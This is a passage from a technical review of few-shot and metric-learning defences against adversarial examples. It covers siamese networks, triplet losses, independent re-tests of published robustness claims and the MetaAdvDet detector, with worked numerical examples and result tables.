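The clean pairs do help, because when a clean dog and a clean cat count as "same" in a detector, the network learns to ignore the subject of the picture. Making more pairs from a fixed set of varied images can also improve training. To attack other classifiers, Kulkarni trained siamese networks on pairs drawn from 5,000 images. Raising the number of pairs from 10,000 to 30,000 increased the share of labels that the attack changed from 44% to 64% on MNIST, and from 38% to 43% on CIFAR-10. Beyond a certain number, adding pairs made no significant difference. Those pairs came from thousands of different images, whereas a one-shot defender's pairs all share one image.

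### Comparing a new input with stored references

A defender who already has examples of other attacks can train the siamese network on those and use the new example only as a reference. Kricheli (2021), in *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition*, presents the best-known use of a siamese network for one-shot learning, a 2015 method by Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov for recognising images when little data is available. With one stored reference r_c for each class c, the simplest way to label a new input q is the nearest-neighbour rule, applied to the embeddings:

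$$\hat{y}(q)=\arg\min_{c}\;\lVert f(q)-f(r_c)\rVert_2$$

Suppose an input lies at distance 0.9 from the clean reference, 0.7 from a reference for a known attack and 0.3 from the newly caught example. The rule assigns it to the new attack. The defender only had to add one entry to a list, without retraining the network.

As with a prototype made from one example, an unusual reference affects every decision. For example, if the embedding is a single number, clean inputs might scatter around 0 and attacked inputs around 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the clean reference is at 0 and the attacked reference is at 1, the boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.5, and about 5% of clean inputs fall on the wrong side. If the attacked reference is at 0.4 instead, the boundary moves to 0.2 and 25% of clean inputs raise a false alarm. If it is at 2, the boundary moves to 1 and the detector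 misses half of the attacks.

### Collins's test

Collins's 2023 library *LittleAdversary*, which accompanies the paper *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Adversarial Robustness*, tests the idea directly. It contains small networks that imitate security-critical tasks. For each network, Collins trains several siamese "verification networks" and several versions with ordinary adversarial training, all with one injected adversarial example unless the user chooses more. Standard attacks expect a model with one input, so Collins adapted some from the attack library CleverHans to produce adversarial pairs, such as two face images.

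The paper seems to be unpublished. The library's README refers to a statistical analysis in the accompanying notebooks but gives no figures, so the project can't yet count as evidence for or against the method.

Beating ordinary adversarial training that is also limited to one example would not prove much, because adversarial training normally generates fresh attacks for every batch, and a single fixed example among thousands of clean ones may hardly change the model. It would be more informative to train the same siamese network with and without the example. If both versions resist the attack equally well, the resistance comes from the architecture or the clean data. Testing a fully adversarially trained network as well would show how much protection is achievable with plenty of examples.

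The experimenter would also have to repeat the training with many injected examples and report the spread of the results, because a single lucky example could make the method look good. The test attacks should use pictures the network hasn't seen, and some should come from other attack methods. The experimenter should also measure accuracy on clean inputs, since a verification network that rejects almost every pair will reject most attacks too.

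A fair test of a siamese network would report results for attackers who can alter one image in the pair and for those who can alter both. In each case the attacker should know the network's weights and its stored references. At a face-recognition gate, an attacker can alter the face shown to the camera but usually not the photograph on file. An attack that alters both images is therefore stronger than the realistic one, and stronger than an attack on an ordinary classifier with the same limit on the change to each image.

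Khalil (2022), in *Developing a Robust Defensive System Against First Order Adversarial Attacks*, reports accuracy figures for a siamese defence, but does not present it as learning from a single example. Khalil's keywords also include the triplet loss, which is related to the pairwise loss but compares three inputs at a time. Accuracy against black-box attacks was 98.9% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, but only 58.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 34.4% on ImageNet. Good results on small networks and simple pictures may therefore be weak evidence of how well a defence will do on harder tasks.

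### Recognising a new cyber-attack

The best measurements of a siamese network with one reference example come from network security. They use cyber-attacks such as password guessing, and can show whether an embedding trained on some attacks is useful for recognising another. Nobody had altered the traffic to fool the siamese network, so the measurements can't show how well the embedding would withstand someone trying to evade it.

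*Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model* used three labelled datasets, each with normal traffic and four kinds of attack. In each experiment, the researchers left one kind of attack out of training and trained the network on 30,000 pairs from the remaining four classes. Half of the pairs had the label "same" and half "different". To classify a test connection, they compared it with one randomly chosen reference from each of the five classes, including the one left out of training, and assigned it the class of the nearest reference. They repeated this with up to 30 references per class and combined the results by voting.

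The table gives results for two of the collections, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. A false alarm is normal traffic labelled as any of the attacks. Random guessing would identify the new attack 20% of the time.

| Attack left out of training | Identified, 1 reference | 5 references | 30 references | False alarms, 1 reference | 30 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing (CICIDS2017) | 64% | 73% | 78% | 37% | 20% |
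| FTP password guessing (CICIDS2017) | 60% | 70% | 78% | 27% | 13% |
| Hulk denial of service (CICIDS2017) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 42% | 24% |
| Slowloris denial of service (CICIDS2017) | 51% | 67% | 73% | 27% | 10% |
| Denial of service (NSL-KDD) | 67% | 79% | 85% | 15% | 7% |
| Probing for weaknesses (NSL-KDD) | 19% | 9% | 3% | 22% | 9% |
| Remote-to-local intrusion (NSL-KDD) | 46% | 46% | 48% | 25% | 12% |
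| User-to-root intrusion (NSL-KDD) | 34% | 33% | 28% | 33% | 21% |

A single reference provides useful information about most of these attacks. On CICIDS2017, the first five references brought most of the improvement gained from 30. The researchers drew new references for every test connection, so the one-reference figures are averages over many possible examples. A defender with only one example would have to use it every time, and could do much better or worse than those averages.

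The false alarms would make the one-reference version hard to use. In CICIDS2017, 90.5% of connections are normal and 1.3% are SSH attacks. Among 10,000 connections in those proportions, a network with one reference per class would identify about 85 of the 132 SSH attacks and raise about 3,300 false alarms. With 30 references, it would identify about 104 and raise about 1,800 false alarms. With five references, the network labelled 21% of normal traffic as attacks, and four-fifths of those labels were for SSH, the new class.

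For probing attacks, more examples made the results worse. The network had learned its embedding without any probes, and with five references it labelled 43% of probes as denial of service and 28% as normal. Voting favours whichever class single comparisons choose most often. If they choose the right class 60% of the time and one wrong class the other 40%, 25 independent votes raise accuracy to about 85%. If they are right only 40% of the time, the same voting lowers accuracy to about 15%. More references can correct for an unlucky example, but they don't change the embedding.

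A new reference can also make the network worse at recognising familiar attacks. When denial of service was the new class in NSL-KDD, the network labelled 55% of probes as denial of service and identified only 43% of probes correctly, although it had trained on probes.

Many of the misidentified attacks still raised an alarm. With one reference, only 16% of SSH attacks passed as normal traffic. But the researchers didn't test a network with no SSH reference, which might also have flagged many of these attacks by their resemblance to other attacks. Some of the percentages also rest on very little data. The smallest class in NSL-KDD has 52 connections, and the researchers set half of them aside as possible references, so its 6,000 test results come from at most 26 different connections.

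### Using a clean image as the reference

A detector can also compare an input with something clean, so it doesn't need a stored example of the attack. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compares each image with a repaired copy of itself. The detector is designed for ℓ0 attacks, which change only a few pixels but tend to change them a lot. In one example, a pixel's blue value jumps from 0.62 to 0.96 while its red and green values barely move. The repair program finds small, isolated spots with such extreme values and fills them in from their surroundings. A siamese network then takes the original image and the repaired copy and decides whether the differences between them indicate an attack.

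Both images in such a pair show the same subject, so the network can't misclassify a difference in subject as tampering. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on one ℓ0 attack, JSMA, detected 99.4% of images from another, CW-ℓ0. The siamese comparison accounts for much of this success. Feature squeezing, an earlier method, detected only 4.1% of attacks when it cleaned images crudely, by reducing the number of colour levels. Zuo and colleagues used the same cleaning with a siamese network and detected 99.6%. Training still required many attacked images, and both attacks leave the isolated, extreme pixels that the method assumes. An attack that slightly changes every pixel may not leave any.

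In Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, the reference is one clean image from the class that the classifier has predicted. If an attacked dog passes for a cat, the detector compares it with a real cat. It doesn't use a siamese network trained on pairs, but it does run several images through one network and compare the results. For each input, the detector works as follows:

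1. It finds the nearest clean image of the predicted class in a reference collection, and makes a copy of the input with random changes to at most three pixels.
2. It applies one small step of the fast gradient sign method to the input, the copy and the reference, and records the direction in which each one's embedding moves.
3. It measures the angles between the three directions, and repeats the process for each of the classifier's four most likely classes.
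4. A separate classifier, trained on clean and attacked images, uses these angles to decide whether the input is adversarial.

For a clean cat image, the three directions are usually similar, because all three images lie in the same part of the embedding, near the same class boundaries. An attack moves a dog image into the cat region from elsewhere, so its direction tends to differ from the real cat's and to change more when a few pixels change.

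Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over five attacks, the AUC was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. Detectors often worked on attacks they had not been trained on. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on the fast gradient sign method had an AUC of 99.7% on projected gradient descent and 90.3% on ADef, which deforms the image. But with one ImageNet network, the AUC on an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner fell from 91.0% to 83.7% when the detector was trained only on the fast gradient sign method.

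The method needs only one clean reference image per decision, but it selects that image from 20,000 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. It uses another 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to generate attacks and train the detector. The method therefore reduces the number of clean references needed per decision, whereas a one-shot defender is short of attacked examples.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the directions similar. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the detector's AUC fell to between 62% and 64%. This attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, compared with about 0.06 in the earlier ImageNet tests, and the larger limit may explain part of the fall. The attack still fooled the classifier on 54% to 60% of the images, depending on its settings.

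## Does a metric-learning loss protect a classifier against attacks it was not trained on?

A defender who compares new inputs with stored examples depends on the embedding, however many examples are stored. Metric-learning defences try to improve the embedding so that an attacked picture of a truck stays close to other trucks, even if the attack is new. Their developers train the embedding by attacking all or much of the training set, often afresh on every pass through the data. The results therefore show how much a better embedding helps against new attacks, but not whether a defender can learn from one example. The best-known of these defences date from 2019, and stronger tests have since weakened or refuted several of their claims.

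### How the triplet loss works

Where the siamese losses compare pairs, the triplet loss compares three inputs: an anchor a, a positive p from the same class as the anchor, and a negative n from a different class. If D is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

$$L_{\text{trip}}=\max\big(0,\; D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\alpha\big).$$

The triplet loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin α. Unlike the contrastive loss, it lets a class stay spread out as long as other classes are farther away.

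Suppose the margin is 0.2 and each embedding has two numbers. A clean truck lies at (0, 0), a clean bird at (0.9, 1.2), and an attacked truck, which is the anchor, at (0.6, 0.8). The anchor's distance is 1.0 to the clean truck and 0.5 to the bird, so the loss is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If training moves the attacked truck to (0.3, 0.4), the two distances swap. Now 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 is negative, so the loss is zero and this triplet stops affecting the weights.

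The choice of negative matters a lot. Another bird at (3, 4) is 4.0 away from the attacked truck's original position, so a triplet with that bird has zero loss from the start. Training on it would not change the network, even though the attacked truck is right next to a different bird.

### An attacked image as the anchor

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, first examined where attacks move images in the embedding. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacked images of trucks that were misclassified as birds landed in the middle of the real bird images. Adversarial training reduced this shift, but most of the attacked trucks still lay among the birds. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to predict the right label but doesn't explicitly constrain distances in the embedding. A triplet loss can directly counter the shift by pulling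 the attacked truck towards clean trucks and pushing it away from the nearest birds.

For each triplet, Mao and colleagues attack one training image with projected gradient descent (PGD) and use the result as the anchor. The positive is another clean image of the same class. The negative is the clean image closest to the anchor among those from other classes in a small random batch, since searching the whole training set would take too long. The network then trains on a sum of three terms:

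$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(a') + \lambda_1 L_{\text{trip}}(a',p,n) + \lambda_2\big(\lVert h(a')\rVert+\lVert h(p)\rVert+\lVert h(n)\rVert\big)$$

Here a′ is the attacked image and h is the embedding in the network's second-to-last layer. L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. Distance in the triplet term depends only on the angle between two embeddings, and the last term keeps the embedding vectors short. After training, the network works as an ordinary classifier and needs no stored references.

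All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255, so none was trained on the four attacks in the lower rows. "Logit pairing" is a rival method that trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.1% | 89.8% | 86.2% |
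| PGD within the training budget, 20 random starts | 45.2% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| JSMA (ℓ0) | 40.4% | 36.9% | 48.6% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 36.8% | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (ℓ2) | 50.0% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 67.7% | 43.5% | 80.8% |

The triplet loss improved on adversarial training against all four new attacks, but against two of them the gain was about four points, slightly less than against the attack used in training. Those two gains may reflect a network that is more robust in general rather than one that is especially good at resisting new attacks. The largest gain, 13 points, was against DeepFool, which Mao and colleagues ran for only two steps, compared with ten for the other two ℓ2 attacks. Longer attacks might have found more errors.

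On MNIST, the gains against new attacks were at most about one point, and the ℓ2 attacks may not have been new. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their budget of 0.1 means that no pixel could change by more than 0.1, and training had already covered changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel.

Mao and colleagues also trained a version with randomly chosen negatives. It scored 49.9% against a single run of 20-step PGD, but 45.6% when the attacker could restart from 20 random points and keep the best result. This modestly stronger attack removed most of the apparent improvement, leaving the score almost the same as with plain adversarial training. Nearly all of the method's gain under the harder test therefore depended on choosing close negatives.

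Mao and colleagues measured the drift by dividing the average distance between misclassified attacked images and the real images of the wrong class by the average distance among those real images. A ratio below 1 means the attacked images lie closer to the wrong class than its own members lie to each other. The triplet loss raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.85 on MNIST and from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio stayed at 0.99, and accuracy under the 20-start attack rose by only 1.2 points.

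### What other versions left out of training

Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, built a similar triplet from an attacked image, its clean original and a clean image of the class that the attack imitates. They trained separate networks on different groups of attacks. The network trained on four attacks that follow the gradient had almost no robustness to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Training on Carlini and Wagner's attack gave decent protection against gradient attacks.

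A network trained on both groups did nearly as well as the specialised ones, but it had already seen both test attacks in training. Only the source of an attack could be new to it, if the attacker had computed the changes on a different network. The triplet loss evidently couldn't make up for a poor choice of training attacks.

Li and colleagues also added their triplet term to existing defences. Adding it to thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a string of bits, reduced the error rate under a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10 from 20.9% to 13.4%. But they list thermometer encoding among the defences that rely on hiding the gradient, a type that other researchers had already broken.

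Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, applied adversarial training to models that, like siamese networks, label an input by its nearest reference. The loss for one image depends on the others in its pair or triplet, so attacking every image at once would mean altering the whole dataset together. Panum and colleagues altered only the positive image, using one gradient step from a random start. They did not alter the negatives because training can become unstable when images of different classes get too close.

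In three of the datasets, the test classes were absent from training, as in few-shot learning. The table shows results for the contrastive loss when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01.

| Test images | Ordinary training: clean | Under PGD | Adversarial training: clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
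| Products on sale online | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |

The resistance carried over to new classes, but the attacks were similar to those used in training. PGD repeats the kind of step used in training, and Panum and colleagues tested each robust model under the norm it had trained on. Carlini and Wagner's attack was a different algorithm, but it also used a norm seen in training. The test was also fairly weak, because PGD ran for only five steps and pushed each image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class, whereas an attacker could also push it towards a wrong class. On the product photographs, the triplet loss scored 39.3% under attack, much worse than the contrastive loss.

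Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, considered the opposite kind of error. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes what the picture shows without changing the classifier's answer. For example, a few strokes might turn a 3 into an 8 while the classifier still labels it a 3. Training a network to ignore small changes can make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

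Ovalle and colleagues' MNIST results show a conflict between defending against ordinary adversarial examples and defending against invariance attacks. A network trained on examples made with the fast gradient sign method had 85.7% accuracy on invariance attacks. Adding a triplet loss for ordinary adversarial examples lowered this to 82.5%, and adding another for invariance attacks raised it to 87.8%. Accuracy on ordinary attacks stayed around 99%. The final network had trained on both kinds of attack, so neither was new to it, and Ovalle and colleagues tried only one method of generating each.

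A metric loss can also support a detector. In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) trained extra embeddings with the contrastive loss inside an adversarially trained network. Their detector flags an input if its ten nearest training images mostly belong to classes other than the predicted one. On photographs of house numbers, the network alone classified 3.2% of images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was absent from training, while the system with the detector correctly classified or flagged 99.4%. Against PGD, the attack used in training, the system's figure was 79.7%, and it fell to 51.3% when the attack was designed to evade the detector.

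### Independent tests of the claims

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

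Croce and Hein re-tested Mao and colleagues' network and one from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019). Mustafa and colleagues give each class a trainable prototype. In several layers of the network, their loss pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class and away from the others. Croce and Hein also tested Pang and colleagues' loss with and without adversarial training. That loss pulls features towards fixed class centres.

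| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss (Mao and colleagues) | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Class prototypes (Mustafa and colleagues) | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Fixed class centres, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Fixed class centres, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% |

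Mao and colleagues' claim largely held in this test. Their method's lead over adversarial training was 3.4 points, down from 4.8 in their own test. Most of the decline came from a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn and uses a different loss.

The claim for class prototypes failed when re-tested. Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the reported figure, but Mustafa and colleagues' headline result was 46.7%, for a network that also had adversarial training. The re-tested network classified 89.16% of clean images correctly, which matches none of the networks in Mustafa and colleagues' main results, so it may not be the one that produced the 46.7%. The re-test therefore doesn't show how well the best version would have done, but it leaves little reason to trust the original method of testing.

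That method used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel could move by the full budget only if every step went in the same direction, and from a random start even that might not reach the far edge of the permitted range. Croce and Hein ran their self-adjusting PGD for 100 steps with the same cross-entropy loss as the standard attack. It cut accuracy to 8.2%, which suggests that a weak search accounted for most of the gap.

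The choice of loss accounts for much of the rest. Cross-entropy gives an attacker very little gradient when the network is extremely confident. With two classes whose scores differ by 5, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 40, every decision stays the same, but the probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

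$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Scores of 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first, give a loss of −4/8 = −0.5, and multiplying all three scores by 40 leaves the loss unchanged. PGD with this loss, again aimed at each wrong class in turn, reduced the prototype network's accuracy to 1.1%.

Mustafa and colleagues had checked their network for hidden gradients, and it passed all three tests. Iterative attacks were stronger than single-step ones, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. The re-test is consistent with this, since gradient attacks left almost no accuracy while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 33.9%. The network's gradients were usable, but the original attacks had used them poorly.

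The prototype loss also has a weakness of its own. For an image with features f, correct class y and prototypes w₁ to w_k, it is

$$\lVert f-w_y\rVert-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\big(\lVert f-w_j\rVert+\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert\big).$$

Suppose two classes have prototypes 10 apart, and an attack can move an image's features by 6, past the midpoint. A clean image exactly on its prototype has a loss of −20. If the network multiplies all its features by 100, the loss improves to −2,000, but the attack now moves the features by 600 and still crosses the midpoint, at 500. As with nearest neighbours in an embedding, distance protects an image only if small changes to the image can't move its features far. Adversarial training discourages that movement because the network has to classify attacked images correctly, but separating clean images doesn't limit it. The two results for fixed class centres fit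 this explanation.

AutoAttack stayed within the ℓ∞ budget that Mao and colleagues had trained on, so it confirmed their advantage only against the type of attack used in training. Only their own tests support their figures for ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks. The best independent sign that the shape of an embedding can help against unfamiliar attacks is HE's strong performance in *OODRobustBench*, though HE combines its spherical embedding with adversarial training and doesn't use a triplet loss.

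### Metric learning in 2025 and 2026

The triplet defence is no longer competitive against the attack it was trained on. In April 2026, Mao and colleagues' network ranked 77th of 99 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The top network had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images.

Researchers still use the basic idea. *C-LEAD* (2025) applies a contrastive loss to clean and attacked images so that both produce similar features. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025), the attacker may alter all three images in a triplet, whereas Panum and colleagues altered one. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) aims to make distilled datasets, which are small synthetic substitutes for a full training set, produce robust networks. It pulls images that are easy to attack towards their attacked versions and pushes them away from the closest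 images of other classes. To reduce the computation needed to find those closest images, it stores embeddings from each class and searches shortened versions of them.

Other work starts from CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. CLIP can classify a picture by finding the closest phrase, such as "a photo of a truck", so a written description serves as the prototype and a new class needs no example pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) builds on the earlier method TeCoA, which attacks ImageNet pictures and retrains CLIP's image encoder to match them with the right text. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks computed with one measure of similarity may fail under a richer one, and that training on them leaves the encoder less robust. Using fuller descriptions improved robustness across 16 datasets. This is evidence that robustness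 transfers to new subjects and datasets, but not that it transfers to new types of attack.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks on attacks they weren't trained on. It fine-tunes them against ℓ∞ attacks, then measures their performance on 23 kinds of input change, including four attacks under each of three norms. It compares architectures, pre-training and training strategies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a metric-learning loss.

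Researchers have also continued to develop prototype defences, with more attention to how they might fail. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) adds a prototype classifier to networks that are already robust. Its developers acknowledge that this obscures the gradient, and they designed a separate attack to test the defence fairly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) combines prototypes with training based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Limiting that constant guarantees that an attacker must make a larger change to the image when the prototypes are further apart, which Mustafa and colleagues' loss did not. If two prototypes are 10 apart and the network stretches distances at most fivefold, an attacker who starts from an image exactly on one prototype must change the image by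 at least 1 to reach the midpoint.

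## Can a detector learn to recognise a new attack from one to five examples?

Training with a metric-learning loss requires attacked copies of much of the training set, and the trained network isn't updated when a new attack appears. Detectors can come closer to learning from a handful of examples, because they only have to flag an altered image. MetaAdvDet, the few-shot detector mentioned earlier, trains on known attacks until a few more training steps can adapt it to a new one. SimCat fits a very small classifier to the output of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Most newer detectors also start from a pretrained network, but they train on a thousand or more attacked images, or on none.

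### Practising on known attacks

MetaAdvDet's detector is a small network with three convolutional layers. For each image, it outputs one probability that the image is real and another that it is adversarial. Ma and colleagues use two copies of this network. The master network stores a general starting point, which the task network adapts to one attack at a time.

Each practice task uses a single type of attack. In the one-shot version, the support set has one real and one attacked image, and the query set has 35 of each. Training goes through the tasks in batches of 30:

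1. The task network copies the master network's parameters, θ.
2. It takes 12 gradient steps on the support set, which change its parameters to θ′. This is the inner update.
3. The adapted network classifies the query set, and the training program calculates how the loss there depends on the starting parameters θ.
4. After all 30 tasks, the master network's parameters move in the direction that reduces the total query loss. This is the outer update.

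If Q_i is the query set of task i and λ is the step size, the outer update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{30}\nabla_{\theta}\,L(\theta'_i,\,Q_i).$$

The loss in this formula is measured after adaptation, so training favours a starting point that adapts well, which may not be the one that works best before adaptation. Suppose a detector has a single parameter θ and there are two known attacks, with losses θ² and ¼(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both attacks minimises the sum of the losses, which gives θ = 2. If the detector can instead take one gradient step, of size 0.4, on whichever attack it faces, that step covers 80% of the distance to the best value for the first attack but only 20% for the second. The best starting point is then θ = 8, close to the best value for the second attack, which is slower to learn. Starting at θ = 8 rather than θ = 2 raises the total loss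 before the step from 20 to 65, but lowers the total loss after it from 10.4 to 3.2.

To adapt to a new attack, the task network again starts as a copy of the master network and takes 20 gradient steps on the few examples available. Ma and colleagues tested this on 1,000 tasks, starting from the same master network each time.

### Nine attacks for training and five for testing

Ma and colleagues trained the master network on nine of the benchmark's fifteen attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They used one more attack to choose the settings and kept five for testing. Three of these five, DeepFool, NewtonFool and EAD, make small changes to pixel values. Another warps the image, and the fifth, the "semantic" attack, turns it into a photographic negative. On CIFAR-10, the nine training attacks provided about 400,000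 attacked images, so the single new example adds to a very large collection of old ones.

The test is somewhat easier than the problem a real defender faces. Ma and colleagues aimed to keep similar attacks on the same side of the split, but EAD extends Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was in the training group. The attacked images in each task also come from a single category of picture, so a detector given attacked images of dogs only has to recognise other attacked images of dogs. In practice, the next attacked image could show anything.

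Ma and colleagues report F1 scores, with "real" as the positive label. Precision is the share of images labelled real that are real, and recall is the share of real images that the detector labels real. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

MetaAdvDet was compared with three other detectors, each fine-tuned on the support set. The first is an ordinary network with the same three layers as MetaAdvDet, but trained without practice tasks. The second, TransformDet, examines how an image behaves under rotation. The third, NeuralFP, trains only on real images and checks for a secret "fingerprint" in the network's responses. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

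| F1 on new attacks, with 1 / 5 examples | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, balanced training data | 0.536 / 0.643 | 0.797 / 0.808 | 0.744 / 0.850 |
| TransformDet | 0.662 / 0.697 | 0.840 / 0.904 | 0.712 / 0.879 |
| NeuralFP | 0.698 / 0.700 | 0.780 / 0.906 | 0.798 / 0.817 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.685 / 0.791 | 0.987 / 0.993 | 0.848 / 0.944 |

MetaAdvDet's excellent one-shot score on MNIST corresponds to roughly one mistake in 75 images. MNIST is an easy case, though, because its digits are nearly black and white, so any grey speckle in the background is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, NeuralFP did slightly better than MetaAdvDet with one example, but it used the best threshold for each test task, which a real defender wouldn't know.

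Much of MetaAdvDet's one-shot performance on CIFAR-10 comes from its earlier training. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "real" and "adversarial" between tasks, so the network could learn which label meant which only from the support set. The score fell from 0.686 to 0.616 with one example, but only from 0.787 to 0.772 with five.

### The score of a detector that never raises an alarm

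The CIFAR-10 scores look much weaker next to a trivial baseline. Suppose a query set has n real and n attacked images, and a detector labels everything real. Its recall is 1, because it labels every real image correctly. Its precision is ½, because only half of the images it labels real are real. So

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12+1}=\frac23\approx0.667.$$

A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.667 on every such task, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

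This baseline assumes that the query sets are balanced. The training query sets are, with 35 images of each kind. Ma and colleagues don't state how the 30 images in each test query set are divided, but an equal split would mean 15 of each kind. NeuralFP's scores are consistent with an equal split. NeuralFP uses the best threshold for each task, so it should never score lower than a threshold that lets every image through, which scores 2s/(1 + s) if a share s of the images is real. NeuralFP's lowest score in the CIFAR-10 tests was 0.696, so at most 16 of the 30 images can be real.

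The next table compares MetaAdvDet's CIFAR-10 scores with the baseline's. The white-box attacks are versions of the iterated fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) and Carlini and Wagner's attack designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

| MetaAdvDet's F1 on CIFAR-10 | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Warped images | 0.811 | 0.920 |
| Photographic negatives ("semantic") | 0.763 | 0.855 |
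| NewtonFool | 0.647 | 0.735 |
| All five new attacks | 0.685 | 0.791 |
| White-box I-FGSM | 0.553 | 0.633 |
| White-box Carlini and Wagner | 0.548 | 0.607 |
| Labelling everything real | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The overall one-shot score is only 0.018 above the baseline, and the NewtonFool score is below it. If the five new attacks count about equally, EAD and DeepFool must average about 0.60. The detector therefore did well on attacks that visibly distort the picture and poorly on those that change pixels slightly. With five examples, the average for EAD and DeepFool would be about 0.72, so the extra examples seem to help.

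The same F1 can reflect very different behaviour, so a score near or below 0.667 doesn't prove that a detector is useless. On 100 real and 100 attacked images, a detector that passes all the real images but catches only eight attacks has an F1 of 0.685 and an accuracy of 54%. One that catches every attack but also flags 48 real images has almost the same F1, but its accuracy is 76%. Accuracy would have been a clearer measure, since a detector that labels every image real and one that labels every image adversarial both get 50%.

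For the white-box tests, Ma and colleagues joined the classifier and the detector into one model with an extra label, "adversarial". The score for this label is the classifier's highest score multiplied by twice the detector's probability of an attack. If the classifier's highest score is 10, a probability of 0.6 gives the extra label a score of 12, so the model outputs "adversarial", while a probability of 0.4 gives it 8, so the model outputs the classifier's top label. An attacker who makes the joint model output a wrong object has therefore also evaded the detector.

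However, this attack targeted the master network before it adapted. The task network then fine-tuned on one or five of the resulting images and was tested on others the attacker had computed against the old parameters. The scores therefore measure how well MetaAdvDet recovers from an attack that doesn't respond to the adaptation. Even so, all four CIFAR-10 scores were below the baseline. The one-shot scores on MNIST were much better, at 0.968 for I-FGSM and 0.920 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

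### A frozen encoder with a small classifier

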